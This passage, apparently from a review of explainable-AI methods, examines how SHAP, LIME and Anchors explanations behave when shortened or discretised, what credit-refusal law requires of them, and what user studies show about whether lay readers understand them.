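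The loan example shows how both problems can arise. Suppose the lender counts debts above $20,000 as high, but the software groups all debts from $15,000 to $30,000 into one range, and debts are spread evenly across it. An applicant has a missed payment, $25,000 of debt and a long time in his job. A third of the debts in his range are too low to count as high, so a rule with all three of his conditions has a precision of 0.67. Leaving out the job condition raises the precision to 0.83. No rule does better with these ranges, so none reaches 0.95, even though the model's policy is as simple as before.

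Delaunay compared five ways of choosing the ranges. On data about Titanic passengers, rules averaged 4.7 conditions when he divided each feature into ten equal groups. The average fell to 2.6 with MDLP, a method that uses the model's outputs to find the smallest number of useful ranges. MDLP also scored higher on a combined measure of precision and coverage (0.93 against 0.33, where 1 is best). On the income data, though, dividing each feature into four equal groups gave the shortest rules, with 6.4 to 6.8 conditions depending on the model. The length of a rule therefore depends partly on how the ranges were chosen, so a long rule does not prove that the model's reasoning was complicated.

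### Which copies count

Precision also depends on how the program makes its altered copies. Filling in the other features from unrelated cases can create impossible applicants, as it does in SHAP. If the program uses only realistic copies, a rule can have high precision even though it names a feature the model ignores. For example, if everyone with a missed payment also received a reminder, the rule "payment reminder and high debt" would also have a precision of 1.

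For text, Delaunay compared the placeholder method with replacement by words of the same grammatical type, using ten texts from each of two collections. For one model of movie reviews, the average rule had 3.6 words with placeholders and 6.7 with replacement words. For the same type of model on tweets, it had 6.4 words with placeholders and 4.6 with replacement words. Ten texts per collection are too few to support a general recommendation, but they are enough to show that the choice of method can affect rule length. In some of his experiments, no rule reached a precision of 0.95, and the software returned one with lower precision. Readers would not know this unless the designer printed the measured precision with the rule.

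The text version behaves sensibly on simple models. Lopardo and colleagues proved that, for models that add up a weight for each word, a close approximation of the algorithm selects only words that push towards the output, starting with the most influential.

The 95% target holds only for copies made the same way as those in the search. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) tested this on a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s. It drew new copies from a statistical model of what such digits look like and found the anchors "quite overconfident", with precision well below the 95% target.

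### Running time

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues needed a few seconds to a few minutes per explanation. The time depends mainly on how long the model takes to run, since the search may run it thousands of times. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured 0.18 seconds for a gradient-boosting model of income and 513 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 judging the sentiment of movie reviews.

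Their remedy, first posted in 2025, reuses earlier searches. The program stores a rough, general rule from each search. For a new case, it looks up the most similar earlier one and swaps in the closest matching features, so a rule about the word "best" might become one about "nice". It then continues the search from this adapted rule instead of starting from the empty rule. This reduced the average time for Llama 3 to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87%. For the income models, the search became about twice as fast.

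The faster search produced slightly longer rules for Llama 3, with an average of 5.4 conditions instead of 4.3, because a borrowed condition may not suit the new case well and the program must then add others. Yu and colleagues also set $\delta$ to 0.6, which they describe as the default. Taken literally, this requires only a 40% probability that a rule meets the precision threshold, compared with 95% in the 2018 paper, so two Anchors explanations can have very different guarantees.

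### Looking for exceptions with logic

For some types of model, a program can translate the whole model into logical formulas and prove whether a rule has any exceptions. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) did this for anchors of gradient-boosting models. In a small example about animals, Anchors gave a rule about hair, milk, teeth and fins to explain why the model classed a pit viper as a reptile. A toad in the same dataset also satisfied the rule, but the model classed it as an amphibian.

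In the main experiment, the share of anchors with at least one exception was 3.0% for the loan data, 80.5% for the income data, 84.4% for data on criminal defendants, 99.4% for released prisoners and 99.7% for German credit data. The test was strict, because a single exception anywhere among all possible inputs was enough to fail a rule, while Anchors allows rules to have exceptions. Many of those inputs also describe people who could not exist.

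*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) deals with the second problem. It extracts regularities that hold throughout the known data and ignores any exception that violates them. For gradient boosting, the average share of anchors without exceptions rose from 14% to 73% across 62 versions of 24 datasets. For two other types of model, it rose from 24% to 74% and from 7% to 70%. Most of the apparent failures came from implausible inputs, but more than a quarter of the anchors still had an exception consistent with those regularities.

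Measuring precision is a fairer test than looking for a single exception. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) measured it for decision trees, where a program can determine exactly which features the model used. With the threshold at 0.95, Anchors failed to produce rules that were both precise and short, whether the copies followed the data or gave every input the same weight. Its rules often included features that the tree had not used for that case. This is harder to excuse than a rare exception, because decision trees are among the simplest models in commercial use.

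Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, still thinks the strict test is right. He points out that the 2018 paper introduces an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter", and he argues that any exception can mislead someone who relies on the rule. He would use neither Anchors nor SHAP where trust matters. The 2018 paper's formal definition is weaker, and a rule that is right 95% of the time can be useful if readers know about the other 5%. But a plain if-then sentence does not mention exceptions, so a lay reader has good reason to take it as absolute unless the designer adds the percentage.

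Rules without exceptions can be computed for some models. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) computes the shortest such rules for linear models that can decline to decide. Exception-free rules are usually longer than anchors because they must hold for every possible input. When Ignatiev and colleagues computed the shortest exception-free rules for their five datasets, the average length rose only from 1.3 to 1.4 conditions for the loan data, but from 2.2 to 6.3 for the German credit data.

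## What is lost when an explanation is cut to a few items?

Complete explanations are often too long to print in a letter. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) looked at models that detect attacks on mobile networks. With 92 features, a SHAP explanation typically had 20 to 25 positive scores, and with 478 features it had between 59 and 90. In *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (2021), Das, Nishimura and colleagues explained a model that predicts what a resident is doing from 33 sensors over 30 minutes. Each sensor's reading in each minute counts as a feature, so SHAP produces 990 scores for one prediction, and Das and colleagues showed people three of them.

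### How designers shorten explanations

The simplest method is to keep a fixed number of features with the largest scores, positive or negative. Das and colleagues kept three. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, kept four and gave them to a small language model, which wrote a few sentences about a credit decision.

The standard SHAP library also limits how many features it shows separately. By default, its waterfall plots have at most ten rows, and the last row combines all the features that didn't fit. The example in SHAP's *waterfall plot* has nine bars for individual features and a tenth that combines three more. Bar plots have the same default limit of ten.

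Force plots use a cut-off on size instead, so the number of items depends on the case. The SHAP library prints a feature's name only if its score is larger than a set share of the total, ignoring plus and minus signs. Snowflake's *Force plots* describes the data company's own version, which has a default cut-off of 5%. With that cut-off, if 30 features had equal scores, each would have 3.3% of the total and none would appear.

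Sparse fitting limits the number of features as it computes the scores. Das and colleagues did this for LIME with Lasso, a regression method that penalizes large weights and so sets many of them to zero. They then refitted the weights of the three remaining features. KernelSHAP has a similar option, and the software company Seldon's guide to the method, *KernelSHAP*, gives a limit of ten features as an example.

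Das and colleagues capped Anchors rules at three conditions. If a rule had more, they kept the first three in order of appearance.

### The refused loan, shortened

The refused applicant's SHAP values are 0.458 for the missed payment and 0.083 each for high debt and a short time in the job. One of her two possible anchors is "missed payment and high debt", with a precision of 1. The cuts have these effects:

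| Cut | What she sees | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Top feature only | Missed payment 0.458 | The scores should add up to 0.625 |
| Top feature and a combined bar | Missed payment 0.458, two other features 0.167 | She can't tell what the other features are |
| Sparse fit with two features | Missed payment 0.5, high debt 0.125 | Time in the job matters as much as debt but gets nothing |
| Rule with one condition | If there is a missed payment, the model refuses | Precision is 0.75 instead of 1 |

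An explanation that shows only the missed payment leaves out 0.167 of the 0.625 difference between the model's output for her and the baseline, or 27%. If she added the missed payment's score to the baseline of 0.375, she would get 0.833, although the model's output was 1.

Leaving out a negative score has the opposite effect. The applicant with a missed payment, a short time in the job and low debt has scores of 0.417, 0.292 and −0.083. If the explanation shows only the top two scores, the total comes to 1.083, which is impossible for a probability of refusal. He also never learns that his low debt counted in his favor.

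A combined bar makes the scores add up again, but positive and negative scores inside it can cancel. In shapiq, a related library, the bar for "other features" is a plain sum. If one hidden feature scored 0.2 and another −0.2, the bar would have no length, and a reader would reasonably think the rest of the application made no difference. Separate combined bars for positive and negative scores would avoid this.

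Sparse fitting can be harder to detect because the shortened list looks complete. In KernelSHAP, it gives the credit of the omitted features to the remaining ones, so the two scores in the loan example still add up to 0.625. But these scores are no longer Shapley values, which would be equal for debt and time in the job.

Cutting damages rules more than lists of scores, because the scores left in a shortened SHAP list are still correct, while deleting a condition from a rule leaves a broader rule that the program may never have tested. "Missed payment" alone covers twice as many applicants as the full rule but is wrong about a quarter of them, and "high debt" alone would be wrong about half. A designer who needs short rules should therefore limit their length during the search and print the resulting rule's precision.

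### When a short list is safe

A short list loses little if a few features have most of the total score. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed a measure of this, which they call complexity. It first turns each score into a share of the total, ignoring signs, and then computes the entropy of the shares:

$$C=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\ln p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j|\phi_j|}$$

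Here $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, $p_i$ is its share, and $n$ is the number of features. Complexity is 0 when one feature has the entire score. It reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when all the scores are the same size.

If one feature in a list of ten has 91% of the total and the other nine have 1% each, the list's complexity is $-0.91\ln 0.91-9\times0.01\ln 0.01$, or about 0.50, and the top three features have 93%. If each feature instead has 10%, the complexity is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, and any three features have only 30%. The refused applicant's list has a complexity of 0.76, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three features.

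The measure can help decide whether to cut a list, but it must be computed on the full list. Deleting the applicant's two smaller scores would lower the complexity of her explanation to 0, which looks ideal but only reflects the deletion. Low complexity is also not evidence that an explanation is right. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, one explanation gives two features the scores −1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Both have a complexity of 0, but they disagree about which feature mattered.

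In real credit models, SHAP values can be spread fairly evenly across features. Pratama and Tseng trained a model with 17 features on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications and computed SHAP values for 100 of them. The top four features accounted for 72.3% of an applicant's SHAP total on average, so a list of four left out more than a quarter. The median applicant needed six features to reach 80%.

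Their language model then cut the explanation further. In the one case they audited, the text omitted the loan amount, which had about three times the score of the next feature. It also attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing, although all three had lowered the predicted risk. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a language model can summarize even a few items inaccurately.

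Some evidence suggests that three features are too few even to describe a whole model. *φ-Table* (2025) summarized models in tables of three, five or seven features chosen by SHAP. Longer tables usually reproduced the model's outputs better, and the largest gain often came from increasing the number of features from three to five. On two datasets, though, the added features made the individual numbers in the table less certain.

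### Features that share a score

When features are correlated, a short list can leave out the most important reason. Suppose the lender's records show a missed payment in five fields that always agree, such as a reminder, a late fee and a note from the collections department. If SHAP fills in unknown features conditionally, the five fields split the credit and get 0.082 each, while high debt and a short time in the job get 0.107 each. A list of the top two features would name debt and time in the job but not the missed payment, although its five fields together have 66% of the total.

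The complexity of the applicant's list also rises, from 0.76 to 1.94, just below the maximum of 1.95 for seven features, although the lender's policy hasn't changed. Filling in features independently avoids the problem if the model uses only one of the five fields, but a trained model may well use several.

Das and colleagues found a similar problem in smart homes. When a resident took a bath, the motion sensors in the bathroom and the closet mattered for many minutes in a row. LIME treated each minute as a separate feature, so all three items in an explanation could be the same sensor at different minutes. Their solution, LIME+, combines neighboring minutes into one item, such as "the front door was open for 6 minutes". The explanation still has three items, but each covers more of what the model used.

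A lender could likewise add up the scores of related fields before ranking them. In the loan example, the missed payment would then return to the top with a combined score of 0.411. The SHAP library can help find such fields. The method in SHAP's *bar plot* trains a small model for each pair of features to test whether one can replace the other. The plot then groups the redundant features. In its example, which uses census data on income, it groups only marital status and family relationship by default.

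Grouping would not have solved every problem in Pratama and Tseng's data. Their model relied heavily on the loan grade, a rating from A to G that already reflects earlier defaults. The separate field for earlier defaults ranked sixteenth out of 17 in average importance. A refusal letter based on the top features would probably leave out defaults, even though they had affected the decision through the grade. Pratama and Tseng conclude that such a letter may be accurate about the model and still mislead the applicant about the decision. A longer list would hardly help, because the field's own score is close to zero. The lender would have to explain what goes into the grade.

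### Comparing SHAP, LIME and Anchors by computer

In *ProfileXAI*, Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues (2025) compared the length and quality of the three methods' explanations. Their system runs all three on each case, picks one using computed scores, and has a language model write it up for an engineer, a domain expert or a non-technical reader. They tested it on a heart disease dataset with 13 features and a thyroid cancer dataset with 16.

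They measure length by effective complexity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines this as the smallest number of important features needed to keep the model's expected error within a chosen tolerance. For the refused applicant it is two, unless the tolerance allows a quarter of the decisions to change. Corrales and colleagues adapted the measure and describe it as the number of features needed to alter the prediction, which is not quite the same.

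They also measured infidelity, which is how badly the scores predict the effect of changing the inputs, and instability, which is how much the explanation changes between similar cases. Lower is better for both. In this table, the first number in each cell is for heart disease and the second for thyroid cancer:

| Method | Effective complexity | Infidelity | Instability | Simulated satisfaction (1–5) |
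|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 3.5 / 4.5 | Not defined | 0.88 / 1.49 | 3.7 / 3.8 |
| LIME | 4.2 / 5.2 | 0.30 / 0.08 | 0.16 / 1.65 | 3.7 / 3.9 |
| SHAP | 8.6 / 7.6 | 0.36 / 0.23 | 1.76 / 1.97 | 3.9 / 4.1 |

SHAP needed the most features on both datasets. The difference between Anchors and LIME is less than one feature and could be chance, since the results varied widely across the 100 cases from each dataset. Corrales and colleagues write that SHAP's complexity gets worse with more features, but in their results it fell from 8.6 to 7.6. The two datasets also used different types of model, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of adding features.

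Using fewer features did not always mean using fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models process). In explanations for non-technical readers, Anchors used the most tokens on the heart data and the fewest on the thyroid data. These counts include the instructions and background material given to the language model, so they are a poor measure of how much a person would have to read.

None of these numbers measures comprehension. Even the satisfaction ratings came from a language model playing the user, and Corrales and colleagues leave testing with real people to future work. The method with the longest explanations got the highest ratings, but the gap was at most 0.3 points. Finding out whether people understand shorter explanations better would require experiments in which people read explanations of different lengths.

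### Why the law favors brevity

The US regulation doesn't set the number of reasons a lender must give a refused applicant, though the CFPB comments that more than four are unlikely to help. Under the same commentary, lenders must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. The commentary doesn't define how large a factor must be to count as principal, which is hard to decide when the factors' scores are nearly even. If a single factor, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name it.

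Lenders may compare the applicant with those who only just passed, rather than with the average of all applicants. The two comparisons can produce different lists of reasons, as two baselines can in SHAP. A separate law requires lenders that relied on a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries about the applicant's credit. Lenders must still give the reasons for the refusal, so an applicant may get two short lists.

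Article 12 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to give people information about the use of their data in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language". The article doesn't specify how many items an explanation should have.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied these words to automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this insufficient. An expert appointed by another Austrian court said the company should disclose much more, including the formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list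 of other scores calculated in the same way.

The CJEU ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. But the explanation must still let her understand which of her data the company used, and the company must provide one even if the calculation is complex. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used that data.

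The CJEU also suggested that it could be sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Neither a list of SHAP scores nor an anchor contains that information.

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of a credit decision, including SHAP scores. They collected nine questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations both hard to understand and lacking in information. Brevity is a legal concern, but State and colleagues argue that a lender can't satisfy the GDPR by saying as little as possible, because the applicant needs enough information to understand the reasons for the decision and contest it.

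## Do SHAP-style feature scores help lay readers understand a model?

Most people can read a SHAP chart well enough to say which feature mattered most, but in most experiments they learned little from it about how the model would treat anyone else. Some published results look better because participants could answer the questions from the chart alone. For example, a refused loan applicant can see that the longest bar is next to her missed payment and name it as the main reason, without knowing what the lender would decide about her neighbor.

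### Reading the scores

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, for explaining QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Occlusion-1 changes only one feature to its baseline value and measures how much the output changes. In the loan example, suppose the baseline is an applicant with none of the lender's three features. The refused applicant's missed payment then scores 1, while her debt and her time in the job both score 0, because changing either one alone would not get her the loan. With the same baseline, SHAP gives 0.667, 0.167 and 0.167.

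Occlusion-1 therefore answers a question an applicant might well ask, but its scores need not add up to the model's output. In one of Rago and colleagues' examples, a patient has a 31.9% risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer, but the six scores on her chart total 108 percentage points. Changing any one of four features alone would remove more than half of her risk, so the scores count much of the same risk several times.

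The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each read four invented patient cases, two with a SHAP bar chart and two with Occlusion-1 scores. Half the participants saw the Occlusion-1 scores as a bar chart, and half read them as sentences, such as "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%". Every explanation listed six features and came with a note on how to read it. The study had no group without explanations.

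Participants could name the most important feature fairly easily, and 72% of the public and 86% of the students got at least three of four answers right. But when they had to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions, they did little better than guessing, which would give 25%. For SHAP, the estimated chance of a right answer was about 32% for the public and 24% for the students. Only the students reading Occlusion-1 scores did reliably better than chance, at about 39%. The test may have been too hard, because the correct description of SHAP was rather abstract ("based on different configurations of values for other features"), but participants had just read much the same description next to the chart.

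They also rated their own understanding from 0 to 10:

| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1, chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1, sentences | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Only the Occlusion-1 sentences significantly beat the SHAP chart on perceived understanding, and they did so in both groups. For the public, then, the simpler calculation made no difference to perceived understanding unless it was explained in sentences. Trust in the explanations was also about 0.4 points higher for Occlusion-1 overall, due to the sentences among the public and the chart among the students. Rago and colleagues could not find a wording that was both faithful to SHAP and easy to follow, so it is unknown whether SHAP would gain as much from sentences.

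In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues asked harder questions about the charts. Their 46 participants all had a background in machine learning, although 34 had never used a method like SHAP. The model sorted homes in Boston into three price classes using five features. Jalali and colleagues renamed these F1 to F5 after people in a trial run relied on what they knew about things like crime rates. SHAP explanations were shown to 22 participants and LIME explanations to the other 24. Participants studied three homes that the model had classed as low-price, then answered questions about how each feature affected two similar homes.

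Participants gained two points for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. The SHAP group averaged 13.73 points and the LIME group 11.42, which was not a significant difference. The SHAP group's average fell from 8.18 on a home the model was confident about to 5.55 on one near the boundary between classes. There was only one home of each kind, so some other difference between the two could explain the drop. If the drop is real, SHAP scores may be less helpful to applicants who narrowly missed approval.

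Participants were poor judges of how well they had done. Jalali and colleagues asked 20 of them which home had been harder, and 15 chose the one the model was confident about. None of those 15 had answered the questions about the other home correctly. Eight people in the SHAP group complained that the charts had misled them. The software rescales each chart, so when every feature has a small effect, the bars can look as long as those for large effects.

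Comprehension scores in other studies can have the same limitation as naming the top feature. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 818 non-experts, using loan decisions and several types of explanation, including SHAP. The comprehension score combined three questions: whether the model would approve this person, which feature had the most predictive power for the decision, and which factors pushed the model towards yes or no. Someone who answers all three correctly has understood the explanation of one decision, but may still know nothing about how the model will decide the next case.

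*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports interviews with nine people about credit decisions. The interviewees generally read the explanations correctly, but when they wanted information that an explanation didn't contain, they often made up an answer without noticing.

### Predicting the model's output

The best result for SHAP comes from *CoAX*, by Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026). They asked 335 online participants to predict which of two labels a model would give to cases with five features. One group never saw explanations. Another saw signed scores, with red bars for one label and blue bars for the other. The third saw unsigned scores, which showed how strongly each feature supported the model's output but not which output that was. Participants practiced on 10 cases with feedback, then predicted 18 cases with their explanations and 18 without. They did all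 of this twice.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues used SHAP for data on types of forest, and LIME for data on income and wine:

| Explanation | Forest (SHAP) | Income (LIME) | Wine (LIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed scores, visible in the test | 94.7% | 85.8% | 83.8% |
| Signed scores, removed for the test | 56.6% | 79.7% | 66.7% |
| Unsigned scores, visible in the test | 61.7% | 80.1% | 65.4% |
| Unsigned scores, removed for the test | 58.6% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
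| Never any scores | 58.0% | 68.4% | 61.3% |

People may have reached 94.7% without understanding the forest model. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 students to think aloud during the task, everyone who saw signed scores ended up comparing the red bars with the blue ones and choosing the label with more. This works because SHAP scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. The refused applicant's bars all point towards refusal, so a reader could predict her refusal without seeing the feature names.

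High accuracy with the signed scores is therefore evidence that people understood the explanation. Once the scores were gone, accuracy on the forest data fell to 56.6%, about the same as in the group that never saw them. The unsigned SHAP scores couldn't reveal the answer, and they didn't significantly improve accuracy even while people could see them.

The LIME results are more consistent with lasting learning. On the income data, people who had practiced with signed scores got 79.7% right without them, compared with 68.4% for people who had never had any scores. Bin Rawshan and colleagues describe such learning as a general trend, but only one of the six comparisons in their significance tests supports it, the one for unsigned scores on the wine data. The table also can't be used to tell whether people learn more from LIME than from SHAP, because the datasets and some of the models differed.

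All these figures exclude another 165 recruits, a third of the total, who failed screening questions about how to read the display. Lenders don't check whether the people they refuse can read a SHAP chart, so one in a refusal letter would probably do worse than it did in the study.

Jalali and colleagues showed participants SHAP or LIME explanations for three homes, one from each price class, and then asked them how the model would class two other homes. The task was difficult because the model had misclassified both. The SHAP group was right in 15 of 44 answers (34%) and the LIME group in 20 of 48 (42%), while random guessing among the three classes would be right 33% of the time.

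Jalali and colleagues then added examples, with explanations, of the model's mistakes and of homes close to the dividing line. Correct answers rose to 23 of 44 with SHAP and 31 of 48 with LIME. Such examples may well help, since they show where the model's prediction changes. But practice could explain part of the gain, because participants were answering the same questions about the same two homes for the second time, and no group repeated the task without the extra examples. At the end, about three quarters of the participants said that the earlier explanations, without the added examples, had not been enough for them to judge a new home.

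### SHAP against no explanation and against counterfactuals

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared SHAP with two kinds of counterfactual. They recruited 236 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Nearly all had a university degree. The model estimated Dutch house prices from ten features, and each participant belonged to one of four groups:

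- The control group saw the model's estimates without explanations.
- The feature importance group also saw SHAP scores.
- The point counterfactual group saw one set of changes to the house that would lower the model's estimate by €50,000.
- The interval counterfactual group saw a range of values for each feature instead of a single value.

Participants first estimated the true prices of 20 houses while looking at the model's estimate and their explanation. Only the interval group came significantly closer to the true prices than the control group, by roughly 0.16 standard deviations. The gains for point counterfactuals (0.12) and SHAP (0.10) were not significant. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so this experiment doesn't show that intervals are better than SHAP.

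Röber and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that participants understood the model better. That seems too generous, because participants could see the model's estimate and get close to the true price by copying it. An explanation that made people copy the estimate more often would therefore have appeared to improve their understanding.

In the next task, which was a better test, participants saw only the features of another 20 houses and guessed both the true price and the model's estimate. After each guess, they learned both figures and saw their explanation again. No group, including the interval group, guessed the model's estimates significantly better than the control group.

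Finally, participants chose whether to use the model's estimate or their own for each of 30 houses, and their chance of winning a £50 gift card depended on accuracy. The interval group chose the model more often than the control group did, while the SHAP and point counterfactual groups did not. When Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten features, the difference disappeared. These choices measure reliance, and the result suggests that intervals made people more willing to use the model even though they were no better at predicting it.

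### Spotting wrong decisions

Explanations might help people notice a model's mistakes even if they can't predict its output. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested this with 159 students, most of whom knew some machine learning. An alert is a positive prediction that a person has to check, such as a suspected fraud.

In the larger experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model had correctly predicted that certain people earned over $50,000 a year. They saw five features and the model's confidence, gave an answer, and then judged the same case again with SHAP scores added. They were right 59% of the time without the scores and 61% with them. The data ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more. Weerts and colleagues measured mental effort on a separate set of cases, and it was also practically the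 same, at 4.74 without SHAP and 4.81 with it on a nine-point scale.

In the smaller experiment, 57 people, mainly graduate students, judged predictions about which pupils would pass mathematics. The model used 13 features, so SHAP had more room to help by identifying the important ones. Weerts and colleagues again found no significant difference in accuracy or effort, but their estimate of the effect on accuracy was too imprecise to rule out a sizable gain or loss.

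The scores did change what people thought about. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw that absences had a large score mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 without SHAP. In the written reflections on the larger experiment, some groups adjusted the model's confidence when scores looked odd. One group noticed that a capital gain had lowered a person's predicted chance of a high income, found this implausible, and concluded that the true chance was probably higher.

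Weerts and colleagues tested whether SHAP improves decisions, not whether it improves understanding of the model. They cite an earlier experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which scores of this kind helped people predict a model's output.

Drawing attention to a feature could still help a refused applicant. The legal experts consulted by State and colleagues had trouble with SHAP plots, but one comment was that customers would at least know where to inquire further, and could contest a decision without understanding the explanation. If the missed payment is a clerical error, a long bar next to it is enough to show the applicant what to contest.

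### Does a more faithful explanation help?

An explanation may fail to help because it is inaccurate. With a real model, researchers seldom know exactly how accurate an explanation is. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by creating both the data and the classifier themselves.

Each case was an artificial curve that moved up and down at random for 200 points. At a random place in each curve, Baer and colleagues added a 30-point peak (class A) or valley (class B). The random part had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people could hardly tell by eye which one had been added. A colored band over the curve, similar to a feature attribution heatmap, marked the region that had decided the class. The band didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley, so people couldn't get the answer from the color alone.

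The 200 participants lived in the UK or the US and had at least a bachelor's degree, and about a third had a technical background. Baer and colleagues randomly assigned them to four groups. For one group, they centered the band on the correct region. For the other three, they shifted it sideways so that it covered 85, 70 or 55% of that region and some of the irrelevant curve next to it. Everyone predicted the class of 20 curves with feedback and then 20 more without it, and the band was visible throughout.

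| Share of the band in the right place | Average accuracy | Could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Compared with fully correct explanations, accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower when explanations were 70% correct and 16.5 points lower when they were 55% correct. Both drops were significant. Reducing correctness from 70% to 55% made little further difference, and Baer and colleagues could rule out an extra loss of 10 points or more. They suggest that understanding may collapse below some threshold. A simpler reason is that people in the 70% group were already close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so accuracy could not fall much further.

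The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy fell by an estimated 6.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so a slightly wrong explanation might reduce accuracy substantially or not at all. Accuracy fell significantly between 85% and 70%, by 8.1 points.

The averages combine people who worked out how to use the band with people who didn't. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants predicted well, and many of the others stayed near chance. Less correct explanations mainly eliminated the high scores, and nobody in the groups with 70% and 55% correct explanations got more than 15 right.

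It is unclear why so many people failed with a perfect explanation. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the colored areas when asked what pattern the classifier used, so they may not have realized they had to look at the curve underneath. Others may have looked in the right place without finding the rule. The task was hard even for someone who knew the rule, because the random part of a curve could partly hide the added peak or valley.

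The quality of the explanations affected how informed people felt less than it affected how well they could predict the AI's decisions. In the group with fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The figure was still 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group, although people in both groups could barely predict its decisions. Ratings correlated consistently with accuracy only in the fully correct group, and even there the correlations were weak to moderate (0.28 to 0.43).

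Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a poor one is worse than none. It also used no real model and no SHAP scores, and 85% overlap on a curve has no exact equivalent in a list of features. But the experiment weakens the common argument that an explanation must be helpful because it is faithful to the model. Faithfulness mattered, since the benefit had almost vanished at 70%, but it was not enough on its own for more than half of the participants.

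A correct SHAP explanation leaves its reader with a similar problem. The refused applicant's scores are exact and show her which features counted, but she still has to work out the lender's rule from them. Baer and colleagues' participants had 20 practice cases with feedback to help them find the rule, while she has one case and no feedback.

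## Do rules help more than feature scores?

An anchor states a rule outright, so a refused applicant doesn't have to work one out from a list of scores. In experiments that let people skip the cases their rule didn't cover, readers of anchors made very few mistakes. When researchers made people answer every case, anchors lost their clear advantage over feature scores.

### Answering only when confident

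In the 2018 paper that introduced Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME explanations in an experiment with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The explanations were similar in size, with at most five items in a LIME list and one to five conditions in an anchor. One model predicted people's income and another predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again. Each student saw anchors for one model and LIME for the other.

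The students first looked at ten of a model's outputs without explanations and predicted its output for ten new cases. They predicted ten more cases after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing two. Ribeiro and colleagues asked them to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know", and measured accuracy on the answered cases alone. In this table, the last column is the product of the other two and is therefore approximate:

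| Data and explanations seen | Cases answered | Right, of those answered | Right, of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, none | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% |
| Income, one LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% |
| Income, one anchor | 43.1% | 100% | 43% |
| Income, two LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 71% |
| Income, two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 54% |
| Prisoners, none | 63.5% | 83.1% | 53% |
| Prisoners, one LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54% |
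| Prisoners, one anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% |
| Prisoners, two LIME | 63.1% | 72.9% | 46% |
| Prisoners, two anchors | 45.4% | 95.8% | 43% |

With one anchor, students were right almost every time they answered. They took an average of 13 seconds per income prediction, compared with 28.5 seconds with one LIME explanation. At the end, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

Students with LIME, however, answered far more cases than students with anchors and got more of the total right in every comparison. On the income data, after two explanations, they also gave no more wrong answers than students with anchors (about 8% of all cases with either method).

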